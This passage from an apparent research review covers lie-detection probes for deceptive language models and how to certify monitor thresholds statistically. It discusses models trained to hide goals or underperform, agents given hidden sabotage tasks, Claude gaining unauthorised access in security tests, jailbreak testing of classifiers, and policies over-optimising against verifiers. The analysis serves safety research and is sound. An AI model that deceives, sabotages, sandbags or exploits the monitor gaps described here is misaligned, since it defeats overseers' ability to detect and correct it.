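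A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then said that it was Qwen. This looks like a lie, since Gemini normally gives its real name, but they conclude that the prompt probably did change the model's belief about itself, which would make the answer honest. Gemini was very hard to talk out of being Qwen, whereas a request to stop roleplaying almost always ended the MASK personas. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen also did not have the same effect. However, a determined liar would keep giving the same answer too, so questioning the model can't fully settle whether it was lying.

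### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

One option is to detect statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. But the researcher still has to know what the model believes, and the questions about reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs remain.

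Another option is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labelled "honest". A detector that only recognises written reasoning about deceiving would pass this test, then fail on a later model that plans silently.

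Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model and then have the model lie about it. They still have to check that the model actually holds the belief, which is as hard as checking any other belief, and harder if they have also trained the model to hide it.

One advantage of studying models in the wild is that an agent's actions may contradict its words. However, natural cases have more alternative explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

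The last option is to train the detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that, without confirmed cases of strategic deception, nobody can find out whether it has generalised, though they don't say that it won't. A developer would want to know this before, say, halting a deployment because of an alarm.

### Lies with and without instructions

Most training examples of deception come from models that researchers told to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) could check how well a detector trained largely on such examples handles deception that nobody asked for. Their prompts gave Llama models an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and a user's question that called for it. Most prompts also told the model to deceive, but sometimes the model misled the user without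 being told to. A judge model labelled the responses, and the researchers resampled each prompt until it had both a truthful and a deceptive response, stopping after ten retries.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses were spontaneous. The detector, a linear probe, scored instructed lies above the truthful response to the same prompt 90% to 100% of the time. It did the same for spontaneous lies 61% of the time when trained on the model's own responses and 54% when trained on responses from elsewhere, compared with 50% for guessing. The corresponding figures for spontaneous lies from the 70-billion-parameter model were 72% and 53%. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's.

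This doesn't show in the overall AUROCs, 0.94 and 0.98, because they average over all the lies and few were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.95 on the smaller model's mixture and 0.98 on the larger model's, where 122 of 2,928 lies were spontaneous.

The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. But Hollinsworth and colleagues don't see the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one case, a religious leader asks about the safety of donation shipments. The "deceptive" response admits, in nearly the same words as the truthful one, that explosives passed through the checks undetected. It is understandable that the probe gave both a score of 0.09.

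Mistaken labels are especially damaging when the labelled behaviour is rare. Suppose a model lies in 50 of 1,000 uninstructed responses, and a judge catches 45 of these lies but also mislabels 5% of the 950 truthful responses. About half of the 93 or so responses it labels as lies are then truthful. Even a perfect detector would get only about 74% of the paired comparisons right, because it would do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones. Errors on this scale are quite possible, since the judge that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their trained models agreed with a human on 43 of 50 responses. Such errors could explain a figure of 72%, but they could not explain figures close to 50% unless nearly all the labels were wrong.

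*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B. Its scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive, and a judge model again labelled the uninstructed responses. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous lies | 98% | 93% |

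The 89% comes from the best of several places to train and apply the probe. Instructed examples were less useful for identifying the type of lie. A classifier trained on them to separate fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Luikham also changed the model's behaviour directly, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a probe's accuracy. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication from the model's activations turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few cases, and the results were scored by the same judge, which had agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels.

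These results conflict with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, although both teams used Llama models of the same size. Luikham built the scenarios to elicit lies, so the lies may have been more blatant. Checking this would require testing each team's probe on the other's examples, preferably with new human labels.

### One probe or several

Even among constructed examples, a detector that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B as it processed simple facts. They used system prompts to instruct the model to be honest or deceptive, and varied the wording, sometimes to target a particular type of deception such as bluffing or concealment. They then tested the probes on ten datasets.

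| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The larger gain is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner after seeing the results. Luck explains only part of it, since a probe they chose on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably. On test sets they generated for 16 known types, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 but ranked among the top three on only 8.

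On one part of MASK, the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance, so it tended to rate truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. It tells the truth anyway, and the probe flags its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may rate honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

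This is the roleplay problem again, and it complicates their conclusion that deception itself comes in many forms. If the label "deceptive" means obeying an instruction in one dataset, playing a role in another and lying in a third, the datasets will need different probes even if the model represents all real lies in the same way.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to establish what the models believed before testing the detector. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have some flaw, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models. Each new model states its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer.

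One of them has been given the belief that the user is female. It uses feminine word forms when asked to translate the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked directly. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief they had been given in 78% of cases on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests they had learned more than a set phrase.

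Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained secret | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

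The probe on the response was close to chance in its verdicts on trained secrets, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can already expose. A model that hides a belief in every setting will never get into the test set.

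### Probes that catch sabotage and unspoken lies

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has the best results so far. It uses the first workaround and looks for falsehoods that a model tells knowingly. It counts a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once a particular pressure is gone, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

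The labels for their 163,016 training transcripts rely mainly on evidence within the conversation. For example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Anyone can check such a label against the transcript, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% are wrong.

The researchers tested the probes on agents with a legitimate task, some of which also had instructions for a hidden side task. A judge model marked the step where the side task began. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, slightly higher than the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). With the largest Qwen agent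 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3.

These labels largely avoid the objections, because the sabotage is in the record regardless of what the agent believed. Steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting that the agent had secret instructions. But the agents were following orders. An agent that sabotages on its own initiative might have different internal representations, just as spontaneous lies may differ from instructed ones.

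Labels are less reliable for lies that the transcript cannot reveal. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint in the form of an answer key with a different answer. If the model switched, they treated its new answer as contrary to its belief. But an answer key is evidence, so the model may sincerely have changed its mind. Asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key partly avoids this problem, but requires the model to know how it would have behaved.

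Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A judge model labelled the answers by whether they were false, and the researchers dropped the doubtful ones. The models sometimes answered these questions truthfully, so they evidently had the information, but a false answer could still be a trained reflex.

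The most direct comparison uses seven of the secret-keeping models from *Did you lie?* and one new model. Each model falsely denied having a goal that it had and truthfully denied having goals that it lacked, so the wording revealed little about which denials were false. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and the median was 0.908. Cooney and colleagues' best probes had a median of 0.75, so better training data and probe designs probably recovered a signal that the earlier detectors missed. However, a much simpler method did equally well, with a median of 0.913. It asks the model if it responded truthfully and compares how likely it is to answer "No" or "Yes".

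The probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working properly, because this model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type mentioned underperforming in their reasoning on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Both findings can be true if the belief is active only when there is maths to do. But if every missed lie can be reinterpreted as not a lie, no result can count against the probe, so the explanation needs evidence from outside it. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such evidence using other models trained to describe activations.

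The new model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and behaves normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona free users meet does not "believe" it has the goal. Whether or not they are right, an auditor who happened to test the free version would miss the goal.

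### What a high score on constructed examples licenses

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they give auditors useful leads, even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

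A calculation shows how differently the two depend on the test cases. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies a hidden goal. The detector caught 94% of constructed lies with a 2% false-alarm rate, but it might catch as few as 9% of real lies, its detection rate for spontaneous lies by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Detection rate on real lies | Chance of a lie after an alarm | Chance of a lie after no alarm |
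|---|---|---|
| 94% | 84% | 0.7% |
| 9% | 33% | 9.4% |

In the worse case, an alarm should still more than triple the auditor's estimate of the chance of a lie, which is reason enough to investigate. The auditor learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. To be 95% sure that the model is honest, the auditor would need a detector that catches at least 54% of real lies, and can't establish that from a score on constructed examples.

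An alarm is useful only if the false-alarm rate also carries over, and it may not. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK and then tested them on their own data. At a 90% detection rate, the detectors that read Qwen models' activations flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. If a detector instead caught 9% of lies and flagged 30% of truthful responses, an alarm would lower the probability that a response was a lie.

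A developer can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate without settling what the model believes. If lies are rare in ordinary use, the rate is close to the share of ordinary responses that the detector flags. There is no similar way to estimate the detection rate. A high score on constructed lies therefore justifies using a detector to decide what to investigate, once its false alarms in ordinary use are known to be rare. It also justifies using the detector to catch sabotage like that in the tests, where the labels come from the model's actions. But it is not enough to clear a model when the detector flags nothing.

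## How many cases it takes to approve a threshold and a checkpoint

Before a monitor can raise alarms, someone has to choose a checkpoint and a threshold and show that together they rarely flag harmless cases. A good AUROC is not enough, because it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. We can calculate how many harmless cases are needed, and it is often more than are available.

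### A high AUROC and no detections

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter instructions an attacker has planted there. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could tell from an agent's activations that it was about to obey such an instruction. Gao ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AgentDojo benchmark, ten times per case. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. Its threshold, set beforehand on separate harmless cases, was meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. But at that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

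Part of the explanation is that the AUROC compares single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases. The probe raised no false alarms either, so its threshold was at or above every score in the test. A lower threshold would have caught something, but the harmless cases used to set the threshold didn't justify lowering it.

Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, had the opposite problem. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10% gave rates of 18.7% for the probe alone and 20.0% for the probe combined with a monitor that read the visible text. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless cases, so about 4 of the 75 new harmless cases should have exceeded it, but 14 did. If both sets came from the same distribution, a result this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets used the same agent and benchmark and differed only in their tasks.

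Gao separates three claims a team might make about a probe. The weakest is that the activations contain the information, which a good ranking of held-out cases can show. The second is that the probe adds something to what a monitor could learn from the visible text at the same moment. The strongest is that the alarms work, which requires fixing a threshold in advance on independent cases and then measuring error rates on enough new ones. Gao applied these standards in four settings. The first two rows are for monitors that combine activations with text, and the last two are for activations alone.

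| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | Adds to the visible text |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | Adds to the visible text |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | Information is present |
| Whether a web agent's task will fail | 0.874 | No threshold set | No threshold set | Information is present |

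The results did not support the claim that any monitor's alarms work. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80%, but that minimum was a choice, and a monitor that catches 72% with few false alarms could be well worth having. The AgentDojo result is more concerning because, at the 10% setting, adding activations to the text monitor changed none of its decisions on the 38 harmful cases.

Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can favour the worse alarm. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% setting, detection fell from 72% to 57%, so the experiment does not support recommending this training method.

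### Where the figure of 59 comes from

Suppose a monitor's true false-alarm rate is α. The chance that it raises no alarm on n independent harmless cases is (1 − α)ⁿ, and a monitor with a higher rate is even less likely to stay silent. An engineer who approves only monitors that stay silent on all n cases will therefore approve one whose rate is α or worse with a probability of at most (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the engineer needs

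n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05, and the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases. At the same confidence, a 10% limit takes 29 cases, a 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

The engineer needs the same number of cases to set a threshold as to check one. Suppose 5% of all harmless cases score above some value. The chance that 59 random harmless cases all score below that value is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Otherwise at least one scores above it, and a threshold at the highest of the 59 scores will flag at most 5% of harmless cases. With fewer than 59 cases, even a threshold at the highest score gives too little confidence. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for the web agent, too few even for a 10% limit, and so set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so a report shouldn't count its lack of false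 alarms as a success.

A test that allows no false alarms can reject good monitors. A monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 1% has a 45% chance of raising at least one alarm in 59 cases, and so failing a test for a 5% limit. With more cases, the engineer can allow a few alarms and keep the same 95% confidence.

| False alarms allowed | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the limit |
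|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 93% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 98% |

The 59 is therefore a minimum, and a team that expects to pass should plan for two or three times as many.

None of this measures detection, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass. Detection has to be tested separately on harmful cases, which are usually scarcer. Even Gao's result of 0 detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

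The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the monitor will be used on. The AgentDojo thresholds passed the calculation and then failed on new tasks, and testing more cases like the original ones would not have prevented that. The test should also exclude cases the monitor was trained on. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in the published refusal data were also in its training set. Detection at the 5% setting was 71% on the requests outside the training set and 72% on all 969, so the overlap made little difference here.

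### What counts as one case

A monitor that scores every step of a task has several chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless task has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An engineer who reports only the 5% rate per step would understate how often the monitor interrupts users' tasks.

Steps in a task are rarely independent, and the false-alarm rate per task depends heavily on how they are related. It stays at 5% if a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on all the others, and rises to 50% if no task has more than one. The false-alarm rate per step is the same in both cases, so measuring it on more steps can't show which one applies.

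Counting steps instead of tasks doesn't even save work. To keep the rate at 5% per task with ten independent steps, the rate per step must be at most 0.51%. Certifying that takes 585 steps without an alarm, about as many as the 590 in fifty-nine ten-step tasks. If the steps within a task resemble one another, those 585 steps may provide much less evidence than 585 independent cases. It is simpler and safer to take the highest score in each task and count tasks.

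The choice of unit can also change the detection rate. Each AgentDojo case in Gao's main analysis consisted of ten attempts, as if a system kept retrying. With one attempt per case and a new threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 in the main analysis. The counts are small, and Gao made this comparison after seeing the main results, but a team still has to decide in advance whether its system will retry.

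An overall rate may also be misleading for some tasks. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% setting came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall and 14% on Slack tasks.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Suppose an engineer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 59 harmless cases and keeps any that raises no alarm. If every checkpoint's actual false-alarm rate is just over 5%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passes. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance will be lower, but the engineer doesn't know by how much.

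One solution is to divide δ equally among the candidates. With 20 checkpoints, each must pass at a δ of 0.0025, which takes 117 harmless cases instead of 59. The chance that any checkpoint over the limit passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the checkpoints' mistakes are independent. The requirement grows slowly, to 149 cases for 100 checkpoints. A threshold that someone adjusts by hand after looking at the results counts as another candidate.

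The other solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of cases and test it once on a second, unseen set. Because only one checkpoint is tested on the second set, 59 harmless cases are again enough. This also gives an unbiased estimate of the detection rate. For example, if 20 checkpoints each detect 70% of harmful cases and the engineer tests them all on 100 such cases, the highest score will be about 79% if their mistakes are independent. On the second set, the checkpoint with that score would detect about 70%.

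Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs. They used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint of each run. That checkpoint beat the last one by an average of 1.33 percentage points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

They also tried choosing by validation loss, which picked checkpoints that were 0.76 points worse than the last one. Choosing by accuracy worked better with about 300 validation questions than with 32, but still didn't clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. So a team that selects a checkpoint should also report how the last one did on the same sealed cases.

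Those models answered questions rather than judging answers. Monitors may well vary more between checkpoints, because a reward model or verifier can overfit or switch rules partway through training.

For monitors, the closest evidence comes from choosing among random seeds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each type of probe with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error, and measured its error on separate test data. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed lowered test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points across probe types and a median of 0.3. Switching from the simplest type of probe to the best lowered it by 3.9 points. Some seeds often did much better on the test data than the chosen one, but they could be identified only by using that data.

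If the monitor will be used to train a policy, its training recipe may matter more than the checkpoint itself. Malik and colleagues advise against simply downloading the reward model that tops their benchmark. They suggest that developers apply its training recipe in their own set-up instead.

### Verifier gain for choosing among answers

A verifier that picks answers needs a different test from one that raises alarms. Its users want to know how much better the chosen answers are than those the policy would give unaided. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this verifier gain and define it as

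gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If the policy is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

gain = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) − p.

The first term is the ceiling on repeated sampling that Iyengar derived. The table shows it for a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

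| Policy's answers that are right | Verifier's accuracy | Accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 33% | 23 points |
| 30% | 83% | 66% | 36 points |
| 50% | 85% | 82% | 32 points |
| 70% | 87% | 91% | 21 points |
| 90% | 89% | 98% | 8 points |

The verifier's accuracy rises with each row of the table, but its usefulness peaks near the top. In the last row, a verifier that accepted everything would be 90% accurate and have a gain of zero.

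Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairings of a policy and a verifier. They let the policy try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Pairings with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the match between calculated gain and improvement was closer with ten attempts than with three.

The calculated gain can still be far too high when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy always solves half of its problems and solves the rest 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. Across all problems, 84% of accepted answers are right, compared with 50.5% of all answers, so the gain seems to be 33 points. But the policy already solves the easy problems, and on a hard one an accepted answer is right only 5% of the time, so the overall success rate rises by just 2 points however often the policy tries. The measure is good for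 comparing verifiers, as the experiment shows, but before approving one, a team should run the actual selection on a few hundred new problems.

The team should also test the verifier with the policy it will work with. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked those of another model family. Stronger models were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Self-checking may add less partly because newer models already check their work as they solve a problem, so they have less to gain from a second check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

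### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They planned their data around how real use would differ from training. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. The ordinary short prompts were all unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. Very long prompts, some close to a million tokens, appeared only in the test set.

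Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error on the validation data. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are rare, and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless question about security.

| Type of probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
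| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

All four probes look acceptable on short prompts, so someone who tested only those could have approved any of them. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack until it is undetectable. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens instead causes false alarms, because each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt could trigger one. The fourth probe averages over short windows and uses the highest average, which avoids both problems without any training on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments.

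Some of the test sets were small. The false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, so that set apparently contained 61 conversations. The best result on it was one false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7.5%.

Kramár and colleagues found their best three designs statistically indistinguishable and declined to recommend a single one. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks in a set that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised. Google has deployed probes based on this work, which is reasonable for one layer of defence among several but would not be if the probe were the only one.

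### Anthropic's classifiers and METR's doubts

A large developer has plenty of harmless traffic to test on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic set its classifiers' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most 0.05%, and lower if any of those queries were harmful.

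The refusal rate also depends on whether we count queries or users. A user who sends 1,000 harmless queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, has a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals probably mostly affect people who work in certain fields. Anthropic's researchers found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with did.

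Detection was much harder to establish. Anthropic paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method succeeded on more than five. An answer counted as a success if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
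| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The paper calls the final system the most robust of the four, but finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for that. If the system's true rate were the same as the two-stage system's, testers would find at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would do so 12% of the time. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, because people learn from their failures.

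Whether testing finds a weakness also depends on who does the testing. No paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Here too, the researchers made a choice on test data, tuning the weighting between the probe and a classifier on the same attacks they used to measure the combined result. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since equal weights did nearly as well and the later attempts by human testers were a fresh test.

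At Anthropic's scale, even a small alarm rate produces many alarms. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. There were four incidents, but an earlier search had found only three because it overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A detection rate measured on the transcripts a monitor receives does not account for incidents in transcripts it never receives.

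Errors of this kind are a problem for broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that severe misalignment was very unlikely to be present throughout Anthropic's models without the company knowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based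 it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Their doubt is about the detection rate, so no number of harmless transcripts can resolve it. A reassuring result, like silence from a lie detector, means little until the developer shows that the methods give a different result for a model known to be dangerous. Such models are as hard to obtain as confirmed cases of deception.

### Approving one verifier

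In this example, a verifier reads the changes a coding agent makes to software. A typical task involves ten changes, and the verifier scores each one, with a higher score meaning the change is more likely to be wrong. An alarm sends the whole task to an engineer. The team has 20 checkpoints and a collection of finished tasks, each from a different software project. Its engineers have thoroughly reviewed these tasks to establish their quality.

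1. The team writes down the use and its limits before looking at any scores. One task is one case, and its highest score counts. The verifier may flag at most 5% of sound tasks and must catch at least half of the faulty ones, with 95% confidence in each.

2. It divides the tasks into three sets: 150 sound and 50 faulty ones for choosing a checkpoint, 208 sound ones for setting the threshold, and a sealed set of 208 sound and 50 faulty ones. The sealed set consists of the most recent tasks, since those are most like the ones to come.

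3. On the first set, it compares how many faulty tasks each checkpoint catches while flagging no more than 5% of the sound ones. It drops any checkpoint that fails the tests for shortcuts. It also compares the winner with the last checkpoint and with a simple rule based on the size of the change.

4. It sets the threshold at the second-highest score among the 208 sound tasks. The sixth-highest would also satisfy the 5% limit, but would then have only an even chance of passing the next step. With the second-highest, the chance is about 94% if the two sets are alike.

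5. It freezes the checkpoint and the threshold and opens the sealed set once. To pass, the verifier may flag at most 5 of the 208 sound tasks and must catch at least 32 of the 50 faulty ones.

Suppose the verifier flags 3 sound tasks and catches 36 faulty ones. The team can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 4%, and equally confident that the verifier catches more than about 59% of faulty tasks. The team approves this checkpoint at this threshold for sending tasks to engineers. It would need to test the verifier again for a new version of the coding agent, because that version's mistakes may look different.

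The team runs the verifier silently for two weeks before acting on any alarms. If 10% of tasks are faulty, it should flag about 8.5% of all tasks. If it flags 20%, either the agent has become much worse or the threshold no longer fits, and the engineers need to find out which.

Other results call for other decisions:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At most 5 false alarms, but fewer than 32 faulty tasks caught | Treat alarms as leads; do not treat silence as approval |
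| 6 or more false alarms | Reject the threshold, and collect a new sealed set before trying again |
| Most false alarms come from one programming language | Exclude that language, or test it separately |
| Too few independent sound tasks for the limit | Abstain from setting a threshold |

After a failed test, a team can't confirm a slightly higher threshold by rerunning the same sealed tasks, because it used their results to choose that threshold. A team that wants two attempts should plan for them by halving δ, which raises the minimum from 59 sound tasks to 72 in each of two separate sealed sets.

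The team should abstain when, for example, it has only 40 sound tasks to test on. Even if the verifier flagged none of them, a verifier with a false-alarm rate just over 5% would also flag none 13% of the time. The team could collect 19 more tasks, or openly accept a limit of 10%, for which 29 are enough. It could also do without a threshold for now and have its engineers review every task, starting with those the verifier scores highest. This order will help them find the faulty tasks sooner if the verifier is any good, and will do little harm otherwise because they review every task anyway.

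## What happens when a policy is trained against the monitor

A verifier that screens a coding agent's work needs retesting whenever the agent changes. If the verifier's score is also the agent's reward, the agent changes at every training step, towards outputs that the verifier scores highly. Some of those outputs are good and others are mistakes that the verifier overrates, and training makes both more common.

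Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers to a maths problem are right, the verifier wrongly approves another 1%, and it rejects the other 69%. The verifier is 99% accurate on these answers, and 97% of those it approves are right. If training made every approved answer more common in the same proportion, the policy would end up right 97% of the time. But on a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, the same 1% of wrong answers would make up 91% of those approved. The result also depends on how easily the policy can repeat the mistake. A stock phrase that fools the verifier on every problem is much easier to learn than mathematics, so it can become the policy's usual answer even if it starts out rare.

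### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the reward models they had trained on their oracle's labels, then scored the results with the oracle.

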